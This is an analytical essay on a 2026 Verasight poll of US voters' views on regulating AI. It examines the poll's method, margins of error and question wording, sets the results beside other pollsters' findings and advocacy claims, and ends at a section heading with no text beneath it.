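# The Verasight poll of April 2026: what it means that 91% of US voters want AI regulated

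## What Verasight asked and what voters answered

On 20 April 2026 the American survey firm Verasight published *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, a poll of 2,840 registered US voters. Of these voters, 57% said the government should regulate AI significantly and another 34% wanted some regulation, which makes 91% in total. The other 9% chose minimal regulation, the lowest option. Voters split almost evenly on whether AI does more harm than good (52% said it does), and 78% expected it to raise unemployment. Asked who should be responsible for AI safety, more voters named the companies that develop AI than named the government.

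Verasight runs surveys for universities, news organizations and companies. Its founders are Peter Enns, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Ben Leff, the chief executive. In 2025 the firm supplied interviews with registered voters to The Voter Poll by SSRS, which Verasight (2025) describes as the survey behind the major US networks' election-night coverage that year. Verasight published the AI poll on its own website, in a report that also invites researchers to field studies with the firm. It says it polled voters because they elect legislators, and that most surveys on AI cover adults in general and so "may understate the regulatory pressure that politicians face".

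### When the interviews took place

The April report has a publication date but no interview dates. A dashboard on Verasight's website, *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), appears to supply them. For that survey, Verasight questioned 3,846 adults from 17 to 19 March 2026. (A line at the top of the dashboard misprints the end date as the day before the survey began.) The dashboard lists 33 questions, first fourteen on the war with Iran, prices and the stock market, and then nineteen on technologies and industries, seven of which concern AI.

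The 2,840 voters appear to be the roughly three-quarters of this sample that Verasight could find in official voting records. Verasight does not state this, but it is a fairly safe inference because the April report links to a dashboard for its data, the AI questions are the same, and answers that appear in both places differ by at most one percentage point.

| Answer (%) | 2,840 voters, April report | 3,846 adults, March dashboard |
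|---|---|---|
| AI: significant regulation | 57 | 56 |
| AI: some regulation | 34 | 34 |
| AI: minimal regulation | 9 | 10 |
| Benefits significantly outweigh harms | 10 | 10 |
| Benefits somewhat outweigh harms | 38 | 38 |
| Harms somewhat outweigh benefits | 29 | 28 |
| Harms significantly outweigh benefits | 23 | 24 |
| Safety is mainly up to the companies | 43 | 43 |
| Safety is mainly up to the government | 28 | 28 |
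| Safety is mainly up to a third party | 26 | 26 |
| AI will raise unemployment (agree) | 78 | 78 |
| AI will improve my daily life (agree) | 51 | 51 |

The April report mostly paraphrases the questions and splits the voters by party, sex, education and turnout. The dashboard gives the questions word for word and splits every answer by age, but its figures cover all adults, including those not registered to vote.

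### Voter files, panels and margins of error

A voter file is a commercial database of American adults. Companies assemble it from official state records of who is registered and who voted in past elections, and usually add data from consumer-data vendors, credit bureaus and political organizations. The file shows whether a person voted but never for whom, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on voter files. A third of Americans thought that whether someone voted was not public record, according to Verasight's *Two-thirds know that whether you voted is public record*, from April 2024.

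To use a voter file, a pollster searches it for a respondent's name and other details the respondent has given. The search sometimes fails because people move and change their names, and each vendor has its own matching method. When Pew Research Center searched five files for its own survey participants, it found between 50% and 79% of them in each file, and 91% in at least one.

A verified voter, in Verasight's terms, is a respondent with a registration record in such a file, rather than someone who only says they are registered. General-election voters are those whose record shows a vote in the 2024 general election, and primary voters are those whose record shows one in a 2024 primary, the earlier round in which parties choose their candidates. Since Verasight describes all 2,840 respondents as registered, the "non-voters" in its April report must be registered people with no recorded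 vote in November 2024. Many registered people across the country did not vote in that election. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) counted 211 million active registered voters and 158 million people who took part.

The respondents came from an online panel, a group of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys for rewards. Pew Research Center (2023) distinguishes probability-based panels, which recruit by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list covering most of the population, from opt-in samples, which recruit by whatever methods are convenient. Verasight uses both approaches. It writes to random addresses and texts random people, but it also recruits non-randomly through what it calls dynamic online targeting. According to Verasight's *Better data starts with better recruitment*,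 the panel has more than 200,000 Americans.

Members must confirm their identity through a mobile phone on a major US carrier, and they earn points they can exchange for cash, gift cards or donations to charity. For the March survey, Verasight also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, gave the same answer all the way down a list, or finished in less than 30% of the median time.

No panel mirrors the country exactly, so pollsters weight their results, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If people without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 40% of a sample, each of them counts one and a half times. The March dashboard does not list the traits that Verasight used. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the firm's usual list: age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education,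 region and metropolitan status, all taken from the government's Current Population Survey, plus party leanings and the 2024 vote. For the samples of registered voters that it supplied in 2025, Verasight instead weighted to the known make-up of registered voters. It is unclear which of the two methods it used for the April figures.

The last of these tools is the margin of error, which Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call a poll's "wiggle room". It is the range around a result that chance in sampling alone would explain 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave some answer, the margin is

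1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when p is one half, and halving it takes a sample four times as large. Weighting makes it larger, because a sample in which some people count double behaves like a smaller one. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance above that of a simple random sample. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, warns that the increase can be substantial.

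Neither the April report nor the March dashboard states a margin of error, but one can be roughly estimated. For 2,840 people, the formula for a simple random sample gives 1.8 points on a result near 50%. In June, with 1,690 respondents, Verasight reported a margin of 2.8 points where that formula gives 2.4, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. If the same design effect applied in March, the margin for the 2,840 voters would be about 2.2 points on a result near 50% and about 1.2 points on the 91%. Figures for a party or an age group are less precise, since a group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin.

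All this arithmetic assumes random selection. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* points out that the margin of error for an opt-in sample has to rest on modeling assumptions. The margin also doesn't cover errors caused by question wording.

### Regulation, for AI and seven other industries

The 91% comes from a question about eight industries, including AI: "To what extent should each of the following industries be regulated by the government?" For each industry, respondents could choose significant, some or minimal regulation. The poll did not offer "no regulation" or "don't know" as answers.

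Verasight found that 65% of Democratic voters wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. The April report does not break down support for "some regulation" by party, but the dashboard does for all adults, a larger sample. In that sample, 65% of Democrats chose significant regulation and 27% chose some regulation, compared with 51% and 39% of Republicans. In total, 92% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans chose one of these two answers.

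Support for significant regulation varied as much by turnout as by party. Among general-election voters, 59% wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of registered voters who had not voted. Among primary voters the share was 71%, the highest Verasight found in any group. The firm concluded that support for regulating AI generally rises with political engagement. It added that the November 2026 midterms made the party gap matter for policy, because AI bills were then moving through legislatures.

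Age mattered less. In the full sample of adults, 56% of those aged 18 to 29 supported significant regulation, compared with 53% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 60% of those over 65. The 30-to-49 group was also the most likely to choose minimal regulation, at 14%.

The full comparison of industries is available only for the 3,846 adults, so the AI row differs by one percentage point from the figures for voters. The last column, like the 91% figure, is the sum of the first two answers.

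| Industry | Significant (%) | Some (%) | Minimal (%) | Significant or some (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 60 | 31 | 9 | 91 |
| Artificial intelligence | 56 | 34 | 10 | 90 |
| Airlines | 45 | 44 | 11 | 89 |
| Stock trading | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84 |
| Online sports betting | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Casinos | 37 | 44 | 19 | 81 |
| Social media | 27 | 48 | 25 | 75 |
| Restaurants | 17 | 44 | 38 | 61 |

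AI came second to pharmaceuticals in the share of adults who chose the strongest answer, significant regulation, and was eleven points ahead of airlines. AI and pharmaceuticals were also the only industries that a majority of Republicans wanted significantly regulated. Verasight pointed to the gap between AI and social media. Fewer than half as many adults wanted significant regulation of social media, even though it has been through congressional hearings and years of public argument. Verasight said this suggested that people see in AI "a different, more serious kind of risk".

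### Benefits and harms

For the question on harm, Verasight listed six technologies and asked about each one, "do you believe that the benefits outweigh the harms?" The four possible answers were that the benefits outweigh the harms, or the harms outweigh the benefits, either somewhat or significantly. This is a forced choice, meaning that respondents had to pick a side, with no middle answer and no "don't know".

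On AI, 48% of the voters said that the benefits were greater than the harms, and 52% said that the harms were greater. Most gave a moderate answer, with 38% saying that the benefits were somewhat greater and 29% saying that the harms were. More voters chose the most negative answer (23%) than the most positive (10%).

Verasight found that 54% of men and 44% of women saw more benefit than harm in AI, a gap about as large as the one between Republicans (53%) and Democrats (43%). Independents were in between at 49%. Among college graduates, 54% saw more benefit than harm, compared with 43% of people with a high school education or less. People who voted in the 2024 general election were slightly less likely to see more benefit than harm than registered people who did not vote (47% against 52%), and more likely to choose the most negative answer (25% against 18%).

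Among all adults in the March sample, those aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its harms (54% versus 41%).

The same sample also rated five other technologies. 89% saw more benefit than harm in airplanes, 88% in cars, 79% in the internet, 49% in social media and 23% in nuclear weapons. The figure for AI was 48%, almost the same as for social media, even though respondents were far more willing to see AI strictly regulated. The most negative answer, however, was more common for AI (24%) than for social media (15%).

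### Who should be responsible for safety

Verasight then asked, "Who should be primarily responsible for the safety of artificial intelligence?" Among voters, 43% chose the companies developing the technology, 28% chose the government, 26% chose an independent third-party body, and 4% wrote in another answer.

The share naming the companies hardly varied by party, at 41% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans and of independents. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to name the government (33% against 29%). Primary voters again differed from other registered voters, as they were less likely to name the companies (37% against 46%) and more likely to name a third party (31% against 23%). Verasight suggested this may be because more engaged voters trust AI companies less and do not want them to regulate themselves.

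The two documents differ slightly on age. In the April report, 47% of voters aged 18 to 29 named the companies, and the report describes them as more likely than others to do so. On the dashboard, which covers all adults, 47% is the figure for people aged 30 to 49, and the youngest group is at 43%. The difference could be real, since the samples are not the same, or someone may have copied a figure from the wrong column. In both documents, older people lean more toward a third party, which was the choice of 32% of voters over 50 in the April report and 30% to 31% of adults over 50 on the dashboard.

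### Jobs, daily life and two questions left out of the April report

For each remaining AI question, respondents said whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, strongly or somewhat. Again, there was no middle option.

The first statement was "AI will lead to an increase in unemployment". Overall, 78% of voters agreed (35% strongly and 43% somewhat) and 23% disagreed, with the total exceeding 100% because of rounding. This was the most uniform result in the survey. Agreement was 81% among Democrats and 74% among Republicans, 80% among women and 76% among men, and 78% among both general-election voters and those who had stayed at home. People with a high school education or less were more likely to agree strongly (39%) than college graduates (30%). Verasight compared the overall result with its January report, in which about seven in ten adults had said that AI would reduce the number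 of jobs for people.

Voters split almost evenly on the statement "AI will improve my daily life", with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing, but more disagreed strongly (23%) than agreed strongly (10%). Verasight describes the 49% as people who think that AI will make daily life worse, but anyone who expected no change would also have had to disagree. Agreement was similar across parties, at 48% among Democrats, 51% among independents and 53% among Republicans. It differed more between men and women (57% against 45%) and between college graduates and people with a high school education or less (59% against 44%).

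Among all adults, those under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to expect AI to improve their own lives (53% versus 47%), but less likely to say that its benefits outweigh its harms (41% versus 54%).

Two more statements appear on the Verasight dashboard but not in the April report, so their results are available only for all adults. One was "AI companies should make their technology available to the military", with which 59% agreed. Agreement rose with age, from 46% of those under 30 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. For the other statement, 60% agreed that they understood the latest AI tools well enough to use them, including 75% of the youngest group and 42% of the oldest.

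## The case that voters are demanding strong rules

Verasight treats these results as a demand. On its March dashboard, it wrote that demand for AI regulation "rivals pharmaceuticals and crosses party lines". In April it warned that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians. Advocacy groups make a similar argument from other polls, but they also conclude that Congress should pass a law. Verasight endorses no proposal, though it predicts that the gaps between groups "will shape what kinds of proposals gain traction and when".

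### From survey answers to political pressure

The argument is strongest when it starts with the 57% who chose significant regulation, not the 91%. A voter who was only vaguely uneasy about AI could have chosen "some regulation". Most chose the strongest answer instead, and they outnumbered those who chose minimal regulation by six to one. On the other AI questions that let voters answer by degree, the most popular answer was always a milder "somewhat". The contrast is partly an effect of the scales, though, because the regulation question had three answers and the others had four, so its top answer covered a wider range of opinion.

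Some people will pick "significant" regulation for almost any industry a pollster names. Verasight asked the same people the same question about seven other industries, which helps to show how much that habit matters. On average, 38% of adults wanted significant regulation of those seven, compared with 56% for AI. Including those who wanted "some regulation" raises the average for the other industries to 80% and the figure for AI to 90%. AI therefore leads by 18 points on significant regulation but by only 10 on the combined measure, so the 56% figure is better evidence than the 90% figure that voters see AI as a special case.

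YouGov got a similar ranking with a different question. In its September 2024 poll, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, which ranked AI first among 40 industries. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites the poll in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

Voters' support for strict AI rules seems to reflect something more specific than dislike of technology companies. If that dislike were the reason, they would presumably want strict rules for social media too. Only 27% of adults did, even though people rated social media and AI about equally on benefits and harms. Verasight did not ask people for their reasons.

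Only pharmaceuticals ranked ahead of AI, and a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. AI had no equivalent requirement, and in June 2026 federal proposals still differed on whether government review of the most capable models should be voluntary or required, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter oversight. So someone who wants significant regulation of drugs may be content with the present rules, while someone who wants it for AI is probably asking for new ones.

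That is an inference, because Verasight's question does not mention current law. But in a February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

The case also rests on agreement between the parties. Republicans and Democrats in the March survey were 14 points apart on significant regulation of AI, and among the voters in the April report the gap was 11 points. By comparison, 71% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats in the March survey agreed that the war with Iran was necessary, a gap of 60 points. In a June follow-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight reported that about nine in ten people in each party said AI companies should have to publish their safety tests. The firm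 called such agreement "rare in today's political climate".

The Republican majority for significant regulation is thin. It was 54% among Republican voters, with a margin of error of nearly four points if Republicans made up about a third of the 2,840 voters, and only 51% among Republican adults. The majority among independents, at 53%, is also thin. It is safer to say that Republicans split about evenly between significant regulation and something weaker, and that few of them (10% of Republican adults) want minimal regulation. This still supports the case, because politicians worry about how many voters a position will anger, and strict AI rules seem unlikely to anger many.

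Verasight found that support for significant regulation rises with turnout, from half of registered voters who did not vote in 2024 to 71% of primary voters. The firm points out that confirmed voters are "the people who actually elect legislators". The primary figure matters most because many congressional districts are so safe for one party that the incumbent's only real danger is losing the nomination, which a smaller, keener electorate decides. Verasight describes Democratic primary voters as "especially pro-regulation", although the text of its report gives no separate figure for them.

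Polls of all adults hardly understate the pressure from registered voters as a whole, whose 57% is one point above the figure for adults. Verasight's warning matters mainly in primaries, where the difference is 15 points, and some of that could come from primary voters' age or party rather than their interest in politics. But if the pattern is real, a politician who wants to leave AI mostly alone agrees with 9% of voters and is furthest from the people who choose the party's candidates.

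### From polls to a mandate for legislation

Most of the groups that use polls in this way already want AI rules, and they say so. The AI Policy Institute says it educates policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". Its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, advocates for a policy agenda to prepare the country for advanced AI. A principle in the institute's mission statement connects the polling with the advocacy: "Effective AI policy must reflect the will of the people."

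The clearest example is the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a press release about two surveys from January and February 2026. The institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both surveys, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president of government affairs, said voters' message was that powerful AI needs safeguards, and concluded "that's why we need AI legislation now".

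The choice of districts and states matters to the argument because a small shift of votes could decide those seats. But the surveys compared guardrails with no regulation, so almost any AI law would satisfy the 81%. The results can show candidates in toss-up districts what most voters there prefer, but they give little sign of whether anyone would change their vote over AI regulation.

By June the AI Policy Institute was connecting its polls to particular bills. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported on a survey of 1,023 likely voters. Of these, 64% wanted the government to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it, and 25% preferred to maximize exports. This result is more useful to a legislator than a general wish for regulation, because it concerns a choice Congress could face. But the question's wording included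 a reason to restrict sales and no comparable reason to maximize exports.

In an April 2026 memo, Public Citizen lists 24 entries from pollsters including Gallup, Pew Research Center, Quinnipiac and Fox News to argue that any lawmaker who sides with the industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". In the most striking entry, a Gallup survey from September 2025, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Citing many polls is a reasonable way to argue, because one poll can mislead if it has an odd question or a bad sample. It is harder to dismiss many pollsters who asked different questions over several years and kept finding majorities for regulation.

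Public Citizen's list of polls is a little smaller than it looks. Five of the 24 entries are polls by or with the AI Policy Institute, and one survey from May 2025 appears twice. Public Citizen also refers to polls from the past decade, but the oldest one listed is from December 2021.

A bigger problem is that the group's conclusions go beyond its evidence. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", and its *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI* says they support a "draconian crackdown". In most of the polls it lists, majorities support milder measures, namely slower development, safety testing, labels on fake content and protection for children. In one Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it.

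Politicians and campaigns use polls for the same purpose. The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto reports in *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Gallup figure and wrote that "it's time Congress listened to the American people". In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers. Democratic Senator Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy", and John Fetterman, another Democrat, called it "China First". Even if nearly everyone agrees that AI needs rules, they can still disagree about a particular rule.

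Some groups cite voters' support for AI rules when they criticize or back individual members of Congress. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, announced in *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) that voters in Representative Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district overwhelmingly opposed what it called her efforts to weaken laws on chatbots and catastrophic AI risk. Public First, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), pointed to "overwhelming voter support for guardrails" as it prepared its midterm campaign. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the network's plans to run advertisements supporting two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, who had worked on technology policy or AI safety.

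News coverage sometimes makes the same inference. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported on a large survey of political battlegrounds and took the results as a sign that lawmakers "will face increasing pressure in the coming months" to support AI legislation.

### Who has cited the Verasight figure

No advocate, lawmaker or news outlet appears to have cited the 91% figure. Sanders used Gallup's number, and the AI Policy Institute promotes its own surveys. Public Citizen's April memo omits the Verasight poll, perhaps because it was finished before Verasight published. But the group's undated page *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* repeats the memo's list of polls under a new introduction and again omits Verasight. Verasight itself left the figure out of its June follow-up.

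One reason may be that the firm never advertised the 91% figure. The text of the April report gives the 57% and the 34% separately without adding them up, though the March dashboard gives a combined figure of 90% for all adults. Another reason may be that people who wanted a very large number could already cite Gallup's 97%.

Advocates of AI regulation may have overlooked a useful poll. Verasight gains from attention because it sells surveys, but it does not campaign for AI laws, so critics can't dismiss its poll as the work of a pressure group. Still, the 91% figure has played no visible part in the political argument, and it is of interest as evidence of public opinion.

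### What the case depends on

The case fails if the 57% is mostly a product of the question and its three possible answers. Reading the result as a demand assumes that people would answer in much the same way if a pollster worded the question differently, for instance by mentioning what regulation might cost. The AI Policy Institute's June survey provides some evidence that they would, since support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight versions of the question.

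The argument also depends on a sound sample. An error of a few points would barely weaken the finding that most voters want more than minimal regulation, but it could erase the majorities among Republicans and independents. The claim about pressure on politicians is more vulnerable to a flawed sample because it relies on the 71% among primary voters. If the primary voters who join survey panels differ from those who don't, that figure could be far off even if the result for all voters is about right.

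For public opinion to put pressure on a politician, some voters must also care enough to vote, give money or call an office because of it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. A January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll on Public Citizen's list was more directly about voting, and 76% of voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI.

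Neither result shows that voters would put AI ahead of another issue they care about. Verasight's March survey can't settle this either, because AI was not among the four issues it asked people to rate by importance. In that survey, 65% called low inflation very important and 60% said the same of low gas prices. The other two issues were Iran's nuclear program and the stock market.

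## The case that the 91% says little about policy

The Verasight poll gave voters no way to say they wanted no regulation of AI. The lowest answer was "minimal regulation", and everyone had to choose an answer, so taken literally, all 2,840 voters asked for some regulation. The 91% figure counts everyone except the 9% who chose the lowest answer. One could just as correctly add the bottom two answers and report that 43% of voters did not ask for significant regulation.

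### What the three answers left out

The 91% combines two of the poll's three answers, so if every voter had picked one at random, about 67% would still have counted as in favor of regulating AI.

Adding a "none" option would probably have changed little. The AI Policy Institute offered "no regulation" in its battleground surveys, and only 6% to 8% of voters chose it. In Verasight's poll, most people with that view presumably chose "minimal".

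Offering a "don't know" option might have changed the results more. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from March 2026, includes four questions about AI policy that let people answer "not sure", and between 14% and 25% did. If a fifth of Verasight's voters had done the same, in equal proportion from each answer, the 91% would have fallen to 73% and the 57% to 46%.

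That likely overstates the problem. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of how people answer questionnaires, found that offering a no-opinion option does not make the remaining answers more reliable. Some people choose that option because they feel torn or want to save effort, and they give meaningful answers when pollsters press them for an opinion.

I'd be wrong to call the missing answers the main trouble, though.

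The wording matters more, because Verasight asked how much regulation there should be but not whether there should be more than there is now. A voter who thinks existing consumer-protection and discrimination law covers AI well enough could choose "some regulation" without wanting any new regulation.

Verasight also didn't specify a rule or a regulator. "The government" could mean Congress, a federal agency or a state legislature. One voter might want a single light national standard that overrides state laws, while another might want her own state to make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. Both would be in the 91%, but they would oppose each other's bills. Verasight also didn't ask respondents to accept higher prices or slower progress in return for the rules. A legislator can't tell from this result alone which bill to vote for.

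### Restaurants and airlines

Added up the same way, the responses show that 61% of adults want the government to regulate restaurants and 89% want it to regulate airlines. Health inspectors already visit restaurants and airlines already fly under federal safety rules. Many respondents may have been approving of that, so it would be odd to read either figure as a call for new laws. The airline figure is one point below the 90% for AI among the same adults. Support for regulating airlines doesn't reflect hostility to them, since 89% also told Verasight that airplanes do more good than harm.

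The total also varies little between most industries. It falls between 80% and 91% for six of the eight, while the share choosing "significant regulation" ranges from 37% to 60% for the same six. The 57% who chose it for AI is therefore more informative than the 91%. The other 34 points come from an answer that at least three in ten adults gave for every industry on the list.

### Opinions formed on the spot

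Many respondents may have had no opinion on AI regulation until Verasight asked for one. Only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues in a mid-2026 poll by the magazine The Argument (2026). People will also answer questions about things they have never considered. When the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law he had made up, a third gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about his work.

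Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) gave the classic explanation of why people who answer the same policy question twice so often change their answer. As Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) summarizes it, Converse thought many people have no real attitude on the issue and politely pick one of the available answers, almost at random. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. The instability is well documented. When interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services in January and June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and chance alone would have produced about 30%.

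Others, including Christopher Achen, blamed the questions. Achen argued that people's attitudes are mostly stable and that their answers vary because survey language is vague. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". Verasight's wording is open to Achen's complaint too, since voters might disagree about whether a duty to publish safety tests is "significant" regulation or "some".

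Zaller and Feldman propose a theory between these two, in which most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people average whichever reasons come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to do so. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people about government spending, job guarantees and aid to Black Americans, and had them talk through their thoughts. A teacher interviewed in May strongly favored more spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some conflict on each issue.

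If this is right, a questionnaire can give people the reasons they use to answer it. On Verasight's dashboard, the regulation questions come right after the ones asking people to weigh the benefits and harms of six technologies, including AI and nuclear weapons. If the interviews followed that order, respondents chose a level of regulation when they had just been thinking about AI's harms and had not been reminded of the possible drawbacks of regulation.

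Random guessing, however, can't account for the result. People who guess choose each of the three answers about equally often, and only 9% of voters chose "minimal", so guessers could make up at most 27% of the sample. If all of them were removed, about two-thirds of the remaining voters would favor significant regulation, a larger share than in the full sample.

The turnout figures also count against Converse's explanation. Zaller and Feldman found that politically aware people generally had more to say about each issue. If empty answers were inflating the 57%, the figure should fall among people who follow politics closely. In Verasight's April report, it rises to 71% among primary voters. People who follow politics may still know little about AI, but they are less likely to pick an answer just to get past the question.

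### Agreeing by default, and picking the first answer

Some people agree with almost any statement in a poll. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and Krosnick puts its average effect at about 10%. It arises in agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions. The regulation question used none of these formats, so acquiescence doesn't directly affect it, but it could affect responses to Verasight's statements about jobs and daily life. Subtracting ten points would still leave 68% of voters expecting AI to raise unemployment, but would lower the share who expect AI to improve their lives from 51% to 41%.

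The order of the answers is a more relevant worry. Krosnick reports that in written surveys with rating scales, order effects nearly always favor the answers that come first, and the dashboard lists "significant regulation" first. The restaurant figure limits how much this could have inflated the AI result. Anyone who ticked the first answer every time also ticked it for restaurants, and only 17% of adults chose it there. Even if all of that 17% ticked the first answer for AI without meaning it, 47% of everyone else would still have chosen significant regulation of AI.

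This limit doesn't cover people who hesitated between the top two answers on AI and chose the one they read first. Their answers would inflate the 57%, which is the more informative figure, but would not change the 91%.

### ITIF's complaints about another poll

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, published a harsher attack on AI polling in March 2026, a month before Verasight's report. *Polling as Propaganda* was about the Blue Rose Research slides. ITIF called the Blue Rose poll "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat", but conceded that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

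ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, along with many companies outside technology. This funding is a good reason to check ITIF's complaints against the slides, which support some of them better than others.

ITIF is right that Blue Rose offered respondents false choices. One question asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving those companies incentives, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. Anyone who thought AI would make most workers richer had no suitable answer except "not sure". ITIF is also right that Blue Rose tested political messages. One sample script warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within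 five years, and the same slide ranked topics by how much videos about them raised support for Democrats.

ITIF's charge of priming is weaker. It says Blue Rose told respondents about an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. But according to the slides, Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in December 2025 and asked the main AI policy questions in a separate survey in March 2026. The line about technology stacking the deck comes from the summary for readers. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying a balanced result, 44% optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, but that result is on the same slide as the alarming one that ITIF says Blue Rose preferred.

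Little of this criticism applies to Verasight. Its regulation question has no emotive language or rigged pair of options, and its poll tested no campaign messages. The phrase "to what extent should" is mildly leading, because it presupposes that some regulation is appropriate. The complaint about selective headlines fits better, because the dashboard lists the combined 90% among its key takeaways, where readers see it before the three answers behind it. Verasight avoids the charge of false choices partly because it didn't ask people to weigh regulation against anything else. Blue Rose did ask people to weigh one thing against another, though it described the downsides unfairly.

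### The gap between AI and social media

A defender of the poll can accept most of these objections and still point to the ranking of industries. Verasight used the same neutral wording and the same three answers for all eight industries. The answers never included "none" or "don't know", which makes the level of support hard to interpret but distorts comparisons between industries much less.

The comparison with social media is the most useful because the earlier list of benefits and harms included both technologies. If that list made people think of harms, it did so for both, yet about twice as many adults wanted significant regulation of AI as of social media.

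The results by age give little support to the idea that people are stricter about AI because they understand it less. Adults under 30 were far more likely than those aged 65 and over to say they understood the latest AI tools well enough to use them, yet the gap between AI and social media was 31 points in the younger group and 30 in the older one. The gap was at least 27 points in every age group.

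Second place in the ranking means only second among the eight industries Verasight chose, which didn't include banks, oil companies or gun makers. People may also judge what counts as "significant" regulation against the rules they believe an industry already has. Verasight thinks the gap between AI and social media arose because people see a more serious risk in AI. Another plausible explanation is that some people pictured social media rules as limits on what they themselves could post, and AI rules as a burden on somebody else.

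## Whether support holds when the question changes

During 2026, other pollsters asked questions about AI regulation that covered most of what Verasight's question left out. Some asked whether the country needs more rules than it has now. Others asked people to choose between regulation and a different policy, and a few mentioned a downside of regulation. Support ranged from 91% in Verasight's poll down to 43%. Most of that difference probably comes from wording, because the two pollsters who repeated a question months later saw support rise by only about three points.

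### More regulation than now

Unlike Verasight, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI should be more or less regulated than it is now. It surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and named no outside sponsor. 48% said AI should be "much more regulated" and 27% said "somewhat more". Another 9% wanted no change, 4% wanted less regulation and 11% were not sure.

That puts 75% in favor of more rules, 16 points below Verasight's total. Another 20% chose "no change" or "not sure", which Verasight didn't offer, and that is more than enough to account for the gap. YouGov's figures suggest that one person in ten among the 91% simply likes things as they are.

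The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more satisfaction with what the government had done. The center twice asked its probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much, or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence." In February and March, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. From 16 June to 19 July, 68% of 1,320 adults said too little, 22% said about the right amount, and 8% again said too much.

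The two pollsters may disagree less than it seems. Only 1% of the center's respondents were unsure, against 11% of YouGov's, so some of the center's respondents without a firm view may have chosen the middle answer instead. Together, the middle answer and the unsure make up 20% in YouGov's poll and 23% in the center's summer survey.

The center's question is probably the fairest of the year's. It is short, contains no argument or frightening example, and lets people say there is too much regulation or too little. Eight times as many said too little as too much. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month or almost every day, 63% still said too little. But the party gap was wider than in Verasight's poll, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying too little in the summer.

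### Regulation against another policy

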